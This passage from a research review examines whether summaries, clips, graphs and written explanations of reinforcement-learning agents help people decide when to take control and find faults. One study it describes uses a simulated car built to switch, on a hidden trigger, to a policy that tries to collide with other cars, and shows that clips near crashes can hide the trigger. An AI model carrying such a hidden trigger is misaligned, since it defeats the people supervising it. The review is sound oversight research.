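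Critical states may also increase trust regardless of how good the policy is, because a policy has probably learned to handle many of the states it treats as critical. Ten pictures of them are likely to reassure people even if the car fails elsewhere. People in the random-states group saw mostly uneventful driving, which gives less reason for confidence. The study had no group without any footage, so it can't show whether critical states raised trust or the other material lowered it.

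Huang and colleagues also suspect that a supervisor should distrust a policy that performs very well but has incorrect critical states, because it has probably not learned what the task requires and may fail in conditions it was not trained on. If they are right, people who distrusted the worse highway policy were reacting to a real risk that its crash rate did not reflect. But the study did not test the policies outside the simulator in which they were trained.

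### Later tests of critical states

No independent team appears to have repeated the highway experiment. Huang's dissertation contains the same two studies. *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that people understand a robot's policy more quickly if they see its critical states. However, several of the researchers had also worked on the 2018 paper, and understanding a policy faster doesn't necessarily mean taking control at the right time. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, critical states did not significantly help people predict how an agent would behave when it started in an unfamiliar room.

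The closest later test of takeover is by Menkes, Hallak and Amir in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025). They define the decision more exactly than the critical-states argument does. At any step, a person can take over from the agent for a fixed number of steps, h, at a cost, c. A single takeover is then worthwhile if

V_takeover(s) − V_agent(s) > c,

where V_agent(s) is the total reward to expect if the agent carries on from state s, and V_takeover(s) is the total to expect if the person acts for h steps and then hands control back. If the agent can expect 80 points and the person could raise this to 84, a takeover that costs 5 points is a mistake. The person's own ability therefore matters as much as the agent's. A state can be critical and the agent can be bad at it, but a supervisor who is no better should still leave it alone.

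Menkes and colleagues built a simulated car with a known flaw. It drove well in three of the four lanes on a highway, but in the leftmost lane it switched to a crude policy that mainly accelerated or mainly braked. Each candidate summary was a set of five recorded drives, which they scored by how well a program could learn to imitate the car from it. A genetic algorithm then searched for a high-scoring set by combining and replacing drives.

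In the experiment, 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. For each of ten questions, they then looked at two paused driving scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. The analysis used only the five questions that had a correct answer. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognize that the car needed help in the left lane.

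The paired questions provide better evidence than the ratings in the 2018 study that a summary can help people recognize where an agent is weak. Participants had to take control in exactly one of two scenes, so they could not do better just by trusting the car more or less in general. However, a real supervisor has to decide whether to intervene at all, and the task did not measure that.

The study also used a weak baseline. A low-scoring summary is a worse choice of drives than a typical one, and the study had no group that saw random drives or went without a summary. The flaw appeared whenever the car drove in one clearly visible lane, so a summary with enough driving in that lane would probably have revealed it, however the researchers had chosen the drives. Faults that depend on a rare combination of speed, distance and weather would be much harder to find.

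Menkes and colleagues argue that a summary meant to help people decide when to take control should not try to reproduce the whole policy. If a car changes lanes for no reason on an empty road, its passenger doesn't need to intervene, so the summary should leave that behavior out. Yet the scoring method they tested rewards accurate imitation in all kinds of situations. They also proposed a score designed to reduce uncertainty about the agent's expected rewards, but left it for later experiments. It is still unknown whether a summary designed for takeover works better than one designed for prediction.

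In their pilot study, participants had to pick out the summarized agent from others that behaved quite differently, and they focused on collisions. If a summary contained a crash, people tended to match it with other scenes that contained crashes, regardless of the car's speed or how it changed lanes. A supervisor who thinks like this may take control whenever a crash seems near, even in situations the car can handle, and overlook less obvious signs of a fault.

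### Knowing a car's limits and acting on them

Research on driver assistance in real cars is a useful comparison because the owner's manual is a kind of summary. Engineers write the manual from what they know about the system, while the policy summaries above come from the agent's recorded behavior. But a driver who has read the manual, like someone who has seen a policy summary, must remember a general description and apply it in time.

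In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues gave some of their 28 participants information about the abilities and limits of a partly automated car, and gave the rest none. Everyone then watched videos of the car in city traffic in a driving simulator and pressed a button when they thought it could no longer cope. The information did not appear to help people decide correctly when to take over. The study was small (14 people per group, if the groups were equal) and could have missed a modest benefit, but unlike the policy-summary studies, it included a group that got no information.

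*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) compared a brochure with a digital tutor that helped people as they drove in a simulator. One group of 19 had ten minutes to read the brochure, which covered five automated functions. Another 19 received the same information from the tutor while driving. As they approached a situation, the tutor reminded them of a relevant limit, such as the car's difficulty with heavy fog, and it explained their mistakes afterwards. It never told them directly whether to take control.

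Drivers with the tutor used the automation correctly more often in the first session and handled takeovers better. Part of this advantage was to be expected, since the tutor was still giving reminders during that session. More impressively, these drivers also had fewer instances of inappropriate reliance on the automation in two later sessions without the tutor, one on the same day and one two weeks later. But only 11 people from each group returned for the last session, and by then those who had used the tutor showed some under-trust. The tutor seems to have made people more cautious, whereas critical states made people more trusting. Greater caution is probably safer in a car, since misplaced trust can lead to a crash.

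Better knowledge does not always change what people do. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, displays that indicated the limits of a car's automation improved drivers' knowledge of specific points but had little effect on their driving in risky events. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people who saw altered images of game states scored 1.65 on understanding the game agents' strategies, compared with 0.8 in the control group (p = 0.001), but their trust was not significantly better calibrated. Experiments that measure only people's understanding of an agent may therefore overestimate how well they will supervise it.

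### Choosing the moment for the supervisor

Another approach is to calculate which moments are important while the agent is running, so the supervisor doesn't have to recognize them from memory. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the criticality of a state as the expected loss of reward if the agent takes a certain number of random actions there before returning to its policy. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent could take while its loss stays, with high confidence, below a limit that the user sets. If the margin is small, even a brief error could push the loss past that limit.

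For an agent that plays the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. Someone who supervised only those decisions could prevent about half of its errors. This estimate comes from a calculation, not a test with people, and it assumes that the person would choose better than the agent. In a fast game, even 5% of the decisions may come too quickly for a person to handle.

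When people take control from a robot, their actions are often no better than the robot's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervised simulated robots on three tasks while the robots were learning. The participants tended to step in when a robot stopped making progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of each action's long-term value. The participants had not seen policy summaries, so the study doesn't show whether a summary would have improved their timing, though a summary would not have made them better at controlling the robot.

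## Do summaries help people find faults and foresee failures in new situations?

The evidence here is weaker than the evidence on choosing between agents. In a study of three flawed or limited agents that played Frogger, no kind of clip gave people an accurate idea of the weaknesses of all three. In a driving study, three of the five people who watched selected clips abandoned the correct explanation of a fault. In a small grid world, people who had watched an agent only in familiar situations did worse than chance at recognizing its behavior in an unfamiliar one.

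People had different tasks in these studies. One was to name a weak spot, meaning a part of the job the agent does badly, such as crossing the river in Frogger. Another was to find what triggers a fault they already knew about. A third was to foresee how the agent would do in conditions it did not meet in training. This third task is a hard test for a summary, because most methods take their clips from the agent's ordinary runs.

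### Which part of the game does the agent play badly?

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three Frogger agents with different abilities. The optimized agent detected cars from a moderate distance. The high-vision agent detected them from far away, which made it so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves. The fear-water agent lost 10,000 points whenever it died in the river, twice what it could earn by getting a frog home, so it never learned to jump onto the logs. The table gives the agents' results over 2,000 games of three lives each.

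| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments by a single measure. Sequeira and Gervasio instead compared six kinds of moments, which form three pairs of opposites:

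- Common and rare situations are the states the agent has visited most and least often.
- In certain situations the agent nearly always takes the same action, while in uncertain ones it spreads its choices evenly. The measure is again entropy.
- A best moment is a state whose value (its highest Q-value) is at least as high as that of every state the agent has seen follow it. A worst moment is a state whose value is no higher than that of any state that has followed it.

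From these they built 11 kinds of summary. Six showed one kind of moment each, three combined two opposite kinds, and one contained a clip of every kind of moment. The last was a single continuous run from a worst moment to a best one. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each.

The analysis covers 77 crowd workers, who each saw six of the 11 kinds. They watched the three agents side by side and believed they were watching human players. For each player, they marked the screen regions where it needed more practice and those where it spent most of its time. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

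The researchers scored the practice question by comparing the regions people marked with the regions where the agent had died. In the table below, 0 means a group's answers matched the agent's record exactly, and 1 means they differed as much as possible.

| Clips | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Worst moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
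| Common situations | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| One run from a worst to a best moment | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Clips of rare situations gave people an accurate picture of the optimized agent and a very inaccurate one of the high-vision agent. Clips of worst moments had roughly the opposite effect. Someone inspecting an unknown agent can't tell in advance which kind of clip to use. The mixture of common and rare situations did best across the three agents, but only on this question. People who saw it were less accurate about where the high-vision and fear-water agents spent their time (0.30 and 0.50).

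Ratings of overall ability varied in the same way. After people watched clips of common situations, their ratings of how far the three agents could get matched the agents' relative levels almost perfectly (0.00), but their ratings of how much help each agent needed were badly off (0.73). After clips of rare situations, the ratings of how far the agents could get were badly off (0.92), and the ratings of help needed were close (0.03). Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single kind of moment is enough, and that showing only good or only bad moments creates false expectations. For example, the optimized agent looked worse than it was in clips of its worst and most uncertain moments.

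The summary with one clip of each kind also gave people a poor picture of the agents on several questions, and they were least confident after watching it. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people, and that they underrated the agents because a good part of the summary showed rare and uncertain situations. They suggest telling viewers what each clip represents and adding figures on overall performance. This seems sensible, since viewers who know that a clip shows one of an agent's worst moments have less reason to think it typical, but the study did not test these changes.

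The poor results for the fear-water agent are partly due to the scoring, which counted deaths. That is a poor way to find the weakness of an agent that avoids what it can't do. Sequeira and Gervasio write that this agent's greatest difficulty was jumping onto logs, so a viewer who said that it needed practice on the river understood it well. But the scoring counted that answer as an error because the agent never entered the river and so never died there. The scoring also left out lives lost by running out of moves, which account for 70% of the high-vision agent's losses.

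A second measure, which compared people's ratings of each agent with its record, has a worse problem. For the fear-water agent, the formula gives a distance near the maximum of 1 whatever people answer. This agent stayed on the first level and lost all three lives in every game, so its record has no spread, while people's ratings always have some. Its distance was 0.98 or 0.99 for all 11 kinds of summary.

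The researchers found that different kinds of clips often led to different answers, but they did not test whether any kind led to significantly more accurate answers than another. They also compared the answers of whole groups with the agents' records, so individual errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The study had no random clips and no group without a summary. Clips of common situations come closest to random ones, and they did better than most of the alternatives on the practice question. The study is good evidence that the choice of clips changes what people believe about an agent's weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about which clips to choose.

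### What sets off a known fault?

Someone who debugs an agent often knows what goes wrong but not when. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, compared two ways of finding out when: watching clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and using ASQ-IT, a system that lets people request the clips they want to see.

Users of ASQ-IT fill in menus that describe how a clip should begin, how it should end and what should happen in between. On a simulated highway, someone might request clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The system turns the request into a logical formula about how things change over time. If s describes the start, e the end and c the condition that must hold, the formula is

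(s ∧ c) ∧ X(c U e).

The first part requires s and c to be true in the first frame. X means "from the next frame on", and c U e means that c stays true until e becomes true. The system then searches a library of recorded drives for stretches that fit. The highway menus allow 30,000 requests. In a separate test, 38 people with no special training answered six questions about what such requests mean, and about 90% answered correctly on four of them.

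For the fault study, Amitai and colleagues built a car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. It then switched to a different policy, under which it tried to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for the trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in order of importance.

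The students first practiced on another car by choosing its trigger from a list of four situations. All eight ASQ-IT users found the right answer by requesting clips of the listed situations. The clip viewers had to wait for those situations to appear, and mostly chose the one they had seen most often.

For the colliding car, everyone then watched the same two videos of the fault and proposed possible triggers. Finally, they checked these ideas with their own tool and gave one answer.

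| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Mean score for first ideas | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Mean number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The mean score rose for ASQ-IT users and fell for clip viewers, but first ideas and final answers were not scored on the same scale. An exact answer earned 3 points and a partly correct one earned 1. First ideas could also earn 2 points if the exact trigger was one of several ideas, but the final answer could not, because it had to be a single idea. Anyone who started with 2 points therefore had to rise to 3 or fall to 1 or 0, even if they had learned nothing. Three of the five clip viewers started with 2 points, compared with one of the eight ASQ-IT users.

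Counting exact answers avoids this problem but leaves very little data. Chance could easily produce a difference like four of eight against one of five (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.57). The groups differed by even more in their first ideas, before anyone had used either tool on this car, and that difference favored the clip viewers. The study therefore can't establish that ASQ-IT helps people find more faults.

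Both ASQ-IT users who initially identified the exact trigger kept that answer, while three of the four clip viewers who initially identified it switched to a more general answer that was only partly right. They switched after watching more footage than the ASQ-IT users, so a shortage of clips was not the reason.

### Why clips near a crash can hide its cause

For a car, the states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV ranks as important tend to be moments just before a possible collision. The trigger in this study was an ordinary position in traffic, before anything dangerous had happened, so the algorithm was unlikely to select it.

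Suppose the car meets the trigger at step 10 and crashes at step 40, and each clip starts ten steps before the important moment. The clip then begins at step 30, when the faulty policy has been driving for 20 steps, so viewers see the crash but not the trigger. The students complained that the clips showed states close to crashes without always including the trigger, and they asked to see more of what came before.

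Such a clip can also mislead viewers, because the car may have moved to the third lane by step 30. A viewer who correctly suspects that being in the second lane triggers the attacks then sees the car attack from the third and may conclude that the lane doesn't matter. This could explain why people replaced the exact trigger with a more general one, although Amitai and colleagues attribute the change to a loss of confidence among viewers who couldn't choose what to watch.

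People also need uneventful clips to rule out wrong explanations. To find out whether the second lane is part of the trigger, a viewer has to see the car driving normally in a different lane while above another car. A method that looks for important moments will tend to leave that scene out, but an ASQ-IT user can request it. One student asked for clips with the car in the second lane and above another car, then for clips with the car above another in any lane, and also checked whether the second lane alone was enough. One of the clip viewers said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

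However, the fault was unusually well suited to ASQ-IT. Its trigger was a lane and a position relative to another car, both of which were in the menus. A fault that depended on speed would have been much harder to find, because the highway menus did not include speed. In a real search, nobody knows beforehand whether the menus contain the right terms. The first author also interviewed every participant in person and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have affected how hard they worked with each tool.

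A fixed summary can still be enough for a simpler fault. In the takeover study by Menkes and colleagues, for example, a single clip could show both the left-lane flaw and its cause. Amitai and colleagues imagine that users would start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then request details.

### How will the agent behave in an unfamiliar room?

An agent that always starts in the same room of a building may take nearly the same route to its goal every time. Its runs then contain no information about what it would do in the other rooms, and choosing the runs more cleverly can't add any. The method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* therefore creates new footage:

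1. The agent acts in its training environment, and the program pauses it at a random moment.
2. A second policy, designed to explore, takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent to a place it wouldn't normally visit.
3. The agent's own policy takes over again, and viewers watch what it does from there.

The explorer has to travel to the new place, so the agent could in principle get there too. Putting the agent down anywhere would be simpler, but many of the resulting situations might be impossible in practice.

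The researchers tested the method on crowd workers, using a grid world of four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten runs and answered ten questions. One group saw random runs, a second saw runs containing the agent's most critical states (those with the lowest entropy), and a third saw runs from the unfamiliar places. All the runs shown to the first two groups started in the same room.

In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually failed, followed by three videos of what might happen next. They had to pick the one that showed the agent's real behavior. In the second task, they had to predict whether the agent would reach its goal.

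| Runs shown | Picked the real behavior | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 14.6% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Unfamiliar places | 36.4% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50% |

On the first task, the group that had seen unfamiliar places did significantly better than either of the others. But it scored barely above guessing, and the gap is large mainly because the other groups did so badly. People who had seen random runs scored 4%. They almost always picked a wrong video, so the runs must have given them a firm but mistaken expectation. One of the wrong videos came from a policy that always succeeded, and people who had watched the agent reach its goal ten times probably expected it to succeed again. The researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well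 in one situation does well everywhere.

This result is a serious reason for caution about ordinary summaries. The random runs fairly represented the agent's behavior in training, yet people who saw them were worse at recognizing its failures than if they had simply guessed. Critical states seemed to mislead people slightly less, but they came from the same training runs.

On the second task, the differences between the groups were not significant. All three groups scored above 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. But each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the researchers asked about all four. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

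The comparison also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the group shown unfamiliar places had watched the agent in the room they were later asked about, while the other groups never saw it there. Even so, the group shown unfamiliar places did poorly on the first task, although the environment was simple and the wrong videos looked clearly different from the right one. The researchers suggest that crowd workers lack the time and background for such a task and that developers might do better, but they did not test this.

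The explorer is also limited to places that exist in the training environment. The researchers expect the method to help when an agent starts somewhere new or when a small part of its surroundings changes, but not when the new situation is out of reach during training or when the effects of actions change everywhere. For example, exploring a simulator with dry roads won't show how a car drives on ice. The grid world was simple enough for the team to program an explorer that could reach every square, which would be much harder in a realistic simulator.

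### A sorting robot and objects it doesn't know

Qian and Unhelkar (2024), in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, begin with a hypothetical nurse who has to predict when a robotic assistant will fail. After a pilot study with six participants, they measured the predictions of 24 people from Rice University in an experiment with a real robot that sorted colored blocks into two bins.

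All participants learned how the robot behaved from an animated version of it. They could watch examples chosen by an algorithm or arrange blocks themselves and see what the robot would do. The only difference between the two groups was that one could also request demonstrations from the physical robot and put anything they liked in front of it. One person tested whether the robot would mistake a green pack of gum for a green block, and another put a shoe on the table.

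The test included 15 questions about familiar arrangements and 15 about situations that the robot's programming did not cover, such as two objects in one place, unknown objects or different lighting. On the familiar questions, people scored 97.2% with the animation alone and 100% with both versions. On the unfamiliar questions, they scored 75.0% with the animation alone and 81.1% with both versions. This difference of about one question was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

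These scores are much higher than those in the grid world, but they don't show that the summaries helped. Every participant received one, so we can't tell what people learned from it and what they would have guessed anyway. Qian and Unhelkar suspect that many correctly assumed the robot would ignore objects it didn't know. That guess works for a shoe on a table, but relying on it would be dangerous with a robot whose mistakes could hurt someone.

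The study had only 24 participants, so it could also have missed a benefit from the physical robot. Participants rated that robot's importance at 6.21 out of 7 on average, and one pointed out that it fails in ways the animation does not. However, each physical demonstration took longer. People with access to both versions spent 8.2 minutes on about ten physical demonstrations and 5.3 minutes on about 54 animated ones.

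### Explaining a failure after it happens

A newer experiment gives stronger evidence that people can find out why an agent failed in changed conditions, though not from a policy summary. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a game world with fictional recipes that could include ingredients such as lava. Each agent's world stayed the same during training. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object and recorded what went wrong.

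Seventy people saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it, and tried to name the change. They chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to take the right action. The images came from a reverse world model, a program that works backwards from an action and its result to the situation that should have come before.

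| What had changed | Video and snapshots only | With images of what the agent expected |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Essential object moved | 33.3% | 86.5% |
| Essential object blocked | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Essential object removed | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| All four cases | 26.5% | 64.9% |

The difference was significant in each of the four cases, and people with the images did not take longer to answer. Most people could not explain a failure just from watching it. They also needed to know what the agent had predicted, which ordinary clips don't show.

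However, the experiment made the images especially useful. Each agent had trained in a single unchanging world, so an image of what it expected looked much like that world before the change, and people could compare this with the changed world to look for the difference. A plain screenshot from training might have worked just as well, but no group saw one. The researchers also identified where the agent first went wrong and showed participants a snapshot of that point. An agent with more varied training might not have such a definite expectation.

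People who saw the images also trusted the agent more (p ≈ 0.034), even though it had failed or worked inefficiently in every case. Understanding a failure may make it seem easier to prevent, but the study did not ask anyone to predict or prevent further failures.

Researchers have begun to run similar tests with agents based on language models. In *AgentStepper* (2026), people looked for bugs in two agents that work on software. For each agent, three of five participants found the bug with an interactive debugger, compared with only one person in the control group. More experienced participants generally did better, and with groups this small, a few of them could have made the difference. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), six people used a debugging tool to list the errors in two failed runs by teams of agents. Both tools help people examine how an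 agent works or what it did in a particular run, which is closer to requesting clips with ASQ-IT than to watching a fixed summary.

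## Do graphs and written summaries work better than video clips?

Graphs and written summaries sometimes work better than video clips, depending on what people have to answer. In a study of robot teams, people answered twice as many questions correctly with a task chart as with an animation of the same events. In a study of single agents, three-quarters of the participants preferred a text written by a language model to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but the text did not detectably help participants recognize an agent.

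Graphs and text can convey things that clips can't. A graph can give the rate at which Pac-Man escapes from ghosts, and a sentence can describe a habit that holds across hundreds of moments. This may be one reason Pierson's data-based explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents led to more correct answers than clips did. But someone usually has to decide beforehand which features of a situation to record, so a graph leaves out anything that nobody thought to label, even if viewers of a clip could notice it.

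### Building an abstract policy graph

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the abstract policy graph. Each node stands for a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow carries the probability of moving from one group to another. To build the graph, their algorithm needs the policy, a record of the agent's moves, the agent's estimate of each state's value (the total future reward it expects from there) and a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a ghost is near. It then works as follows:

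1. It sorts the recorded states by the action the policy takes in them.
2. Within each group, it measures how much each feature matters to the value of a state.
3. It finds the feature that matters most in any group and splits that group in two, with the feature present in one half and absent in the other. It repeats this until no feature in any group matters more than a set threshold.
4. It counts the moves between the finished groups. If 160 of the 200 recorded moves from group C lead to group D, the arrow from C to D gets a probability of 0.80.

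The importance of a feature in steps 2 and 3 is the size of

(q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group that these states make up. Suppose that half the states in which Pac-Man flees have a second ghost nearby. Their average value is 200, while that of the other half is 300. The importance of the second ghost is then 100 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 50. If only a tenth of the states had a second ghost, it would be 100 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 30. With a threshold of 60, the algorithm would leave the group whole in both cases.

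The next table describes an invented Pac-Man agent that chooses among four options at each junction. The table leaves out lost lives for simplicity. A diagram of it would have four nodes and an arrow for every probability above zero.

| Group now | What Pac-Man does | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no ghost near | Heads for an ordinary pellet | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
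| B: ghost near, no power pellet near | Flees | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C: ghost and power pellet near | Heads for the power pellet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| D: ghosts edible | Chases them | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Someone who sees Pac-Man at a junction with a ghost and a power pellet nearby can predict that it will head for the power pellet and, with a probability of 0.80, be chasing ghosts at the next junction. If Pac-Man is fleeing in group B, it can be chasing ghosts two junctions later only by passing through C, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. The zero at the end of the first row shows that Pac-Man never ate a power pellet in the recorded runs while no ghost was near, so it seems to save them for emergencies. Someone watching video clips would need a lot of footage to be sure of that.

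However, the numbers are averages. Group C might contain some power pellets one step away, which Pac-Man always reaches, and others three steps away, which it reaches 60% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, the graph shows 0.80, which is wrong for both. Predicting several moves ahead also requires assuming that what happens next depends only on the current group, not on what happened before.

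Topin and Veloso tested the effect of this assumption by computer, using an artificial manufacturing task in which an agent makes items from other items. When the outcomes of actions were certain, the graph consistently predicted the agent's later actions. When outcomes depended partly on chance, accuracy declined steadily as the predictions reached further ahead, but it did not collapse. The graphs also stayed much smaller than the tasks they described, even when there were about a billion possible states. These tests show that a graph can describe an agent well, but not that people can use it. Topin and Veloso wrote that a user study was in progress.

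### What people made of graphs and charts

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents agents' policies as graphs with plain-language descriptions. It reports that end users interpreted the policies accurately 80% of the time with these graphs, compared with 10% for the next best method. The 10% suggests that people understood almost nothing from the other method's explanation, so it was easy to beat. The 80% is more informative, but its significance depends on how much people could have guessed without a graph.

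Graphs quickly become unwieldy when several robots work together, because each node describes the whole team. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a small search-and-rescue task with three robots produced a graph with 63 nodes and 577 transitions. With five robots, the graph had 839 nodes. The researchers considered graphs with hundreds of nodes too complex for people, so they extracted a simpler chart from the graphs.

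To make the chart, their program finds the most probable path through the graph from the start of the mission to the completion of every task. It gives each arrow a length of −log p, where p is the arrow's probability, so the shortest path is also the most probable. The chart has a row for each robot and a column for each point on the path where robots complete a task. In the three-robot example, a drone and a ground robot rescue a victim, then two ground robots remove an obstacle, and finally the drone fights a fire.

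The study's 116 participants each answered two questions with charts and two with animations of the most likely path. On average, they got 1.8 out of 2 right with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. The charts and animations were based on the same events, which makes this a useful comparison of formats. The significance test treated the 464 answers as if each came from a different person, which overstates how certain the result is, but the difference is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

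The questions suited the chart, though. One was which robots are required to remove an obstacle. A reader can find the answer in a single column of the chart, whereas someone watching the animation has to catch the moment when those robots work together. The result shows that charts are better for looking up who did what, but not necessarily for predicting what the team will do on a different map.

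Both formats also showed only the most likely path, which may still be unlikely. If a path has seven moves and each has a probability of 0.8, the team follows the whole path in only about 21% of runs. The chart doesn't show whether, in the other runs, the robots complete the same tasks in the same order by another route or divide the work differently.

Participants' ratings barely reflected the difference in their scores. They rated the chart significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. They rated the animation slightly higher on average for understanding, reliability and trust, but these differences were not significant.

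### Why one graph per robot can mislead

In the 2022 study, one policy controlled the whole team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* covers teams in which each robot has its own policy, sees only what is nearby and acts without a shared clock. An obvious way to summarize such a team is to draw a graph for each robot, highlight that robot's most likely sequence of tasks and put the graphs side by side.

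The most likely behaviors of the individual robots, taken together, may be something the team never does. Suppose exactly one of three robots fights a fire in every run. Robot 1 does it in 40% of runs, and robots 2 and 3 in 30% each. Each robot stays away from the fire in most runs, so none of the three highlighted sequences includes firefighting. A reader would conclude that the team usually lets the fire burn, although it puts the fire out every time.

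Separate graphs can also hide the order of events. If robot 1 rescues a victim and then helps robot 2 clear rubble, and robot 2 then fights a fire, the rescue must have come before the firefighting. Neither robot's graph shows this alone, so the reader has to work it out from the task that appears in both.

The new method makes these connections with a Hasse diagram, in which arrows show which tasks come before others. It gives each task one node, labeled with all the robots that took part. It then draws an arrow between consecutive tasks on each robot's list and removes any arrow that a longer chain of arrows makes unnecessary. In the example, this produces a single chain from the rescue to the rubble to the fire. If a third robot delivers supplies on its own, no arrow connects that delivery to the other tasks, because the robots' records don't show when it happened relative to them.

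Participants saw a table of which robots did which tasks, a list of rules about task order, and the three most frequent plans from 100 runs with their frequencies. They did not have to read the diagrams themselves, so the experiment compared tables and short rules with side-by-side graphs.

Twenty people used both kinds of summary and answered six questions with each. They averaged 4.25 correct answers (71%) with the new summary and 3.1 (52%) with the separate graphs. The difference was significant (p ≤ 0.01), and this time the test compared each person's two scores. Some questions were about which robots could or most likely would complete a task, and others were about whether one task always had to come before another. Most of these are hard to answer from separate graphs, so the study is better evidence for describing the team as a whole than for any particular format. People took about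 as long with either summary, and again they rated the new one significantly higher only for completeness.

The new method may be less helpful for large teams. In a task with nine robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so no plan was more frequent than the others. A summary of the three most frequent plans would then be close to a random sample of three runs. The average diagram had about eight nodes, compared with 534 in the side-by-side graphs, but each diagram covers only one run, while the graphs cover all 100.

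### Written answers about a team

Both papers on robot teams also tested short written answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" Participants used these answers to predict what the robots would do, which is harder than looking up a task in a chart.

In the 2022 study, an older method sometimes gave irrelevant conditions, such as whether a ground robot had detected a fire, and left out that the drone needed a partner. An improved method named the robots that had to cooperate and dropped the irrelevant conditions. On average, people answered 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the improved method's answers and 2.3 with the older method's.

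The published sample questions offer two, two and six choices. If the six questions were split evenly among these formats, people would get about 2.3 right by guessing. An explanation can therefore be grammatical and based on real recorded behavior, yet not help readers do better than guessing.

In the study of decentralized teams, another group of 21 people made predictions using two kinds of answers. The new kind distinguished between what must happen and what may happen. For example, an answer could state that task A must be complete before two robots can do task C, and that task B may also need to be. The other kind merged separate explanations for each robot and didn't include this uncertainty. People made significantly more correct predictions with the new answers on all three types of question, and were no slower. This is encouraging, because a summary that includes uncertainty is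 more accurate than one that shows only the most likely behavior.

### Summaries written by a language model

Answers like these come from fixed sentence templates. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, instead had a large language model write a description of the whole policy. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the method to longer games. It has four steps:

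1. The trained agent plays a number of games, 50 in most of the experiments. A program turns each observation and action into text, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left" and "move forward".
2. The researchers give these records to the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, along with the running reward, a description of the task and instructions to look for recurring patterns, weaknesses and changes between games.
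3. If the records are too long for the model to read at once, the model summarizes them in parts and then summarizes the summaries.
4. The model writes several versions (ten in the 2025 paper). Another program represents the meaning of each version as a list of numbers, finds the average and picks the version whose distance from that average is in the middle of the ranking. The versions nearest the average tend to be general, and those farthest away tend to dwell on particular details.

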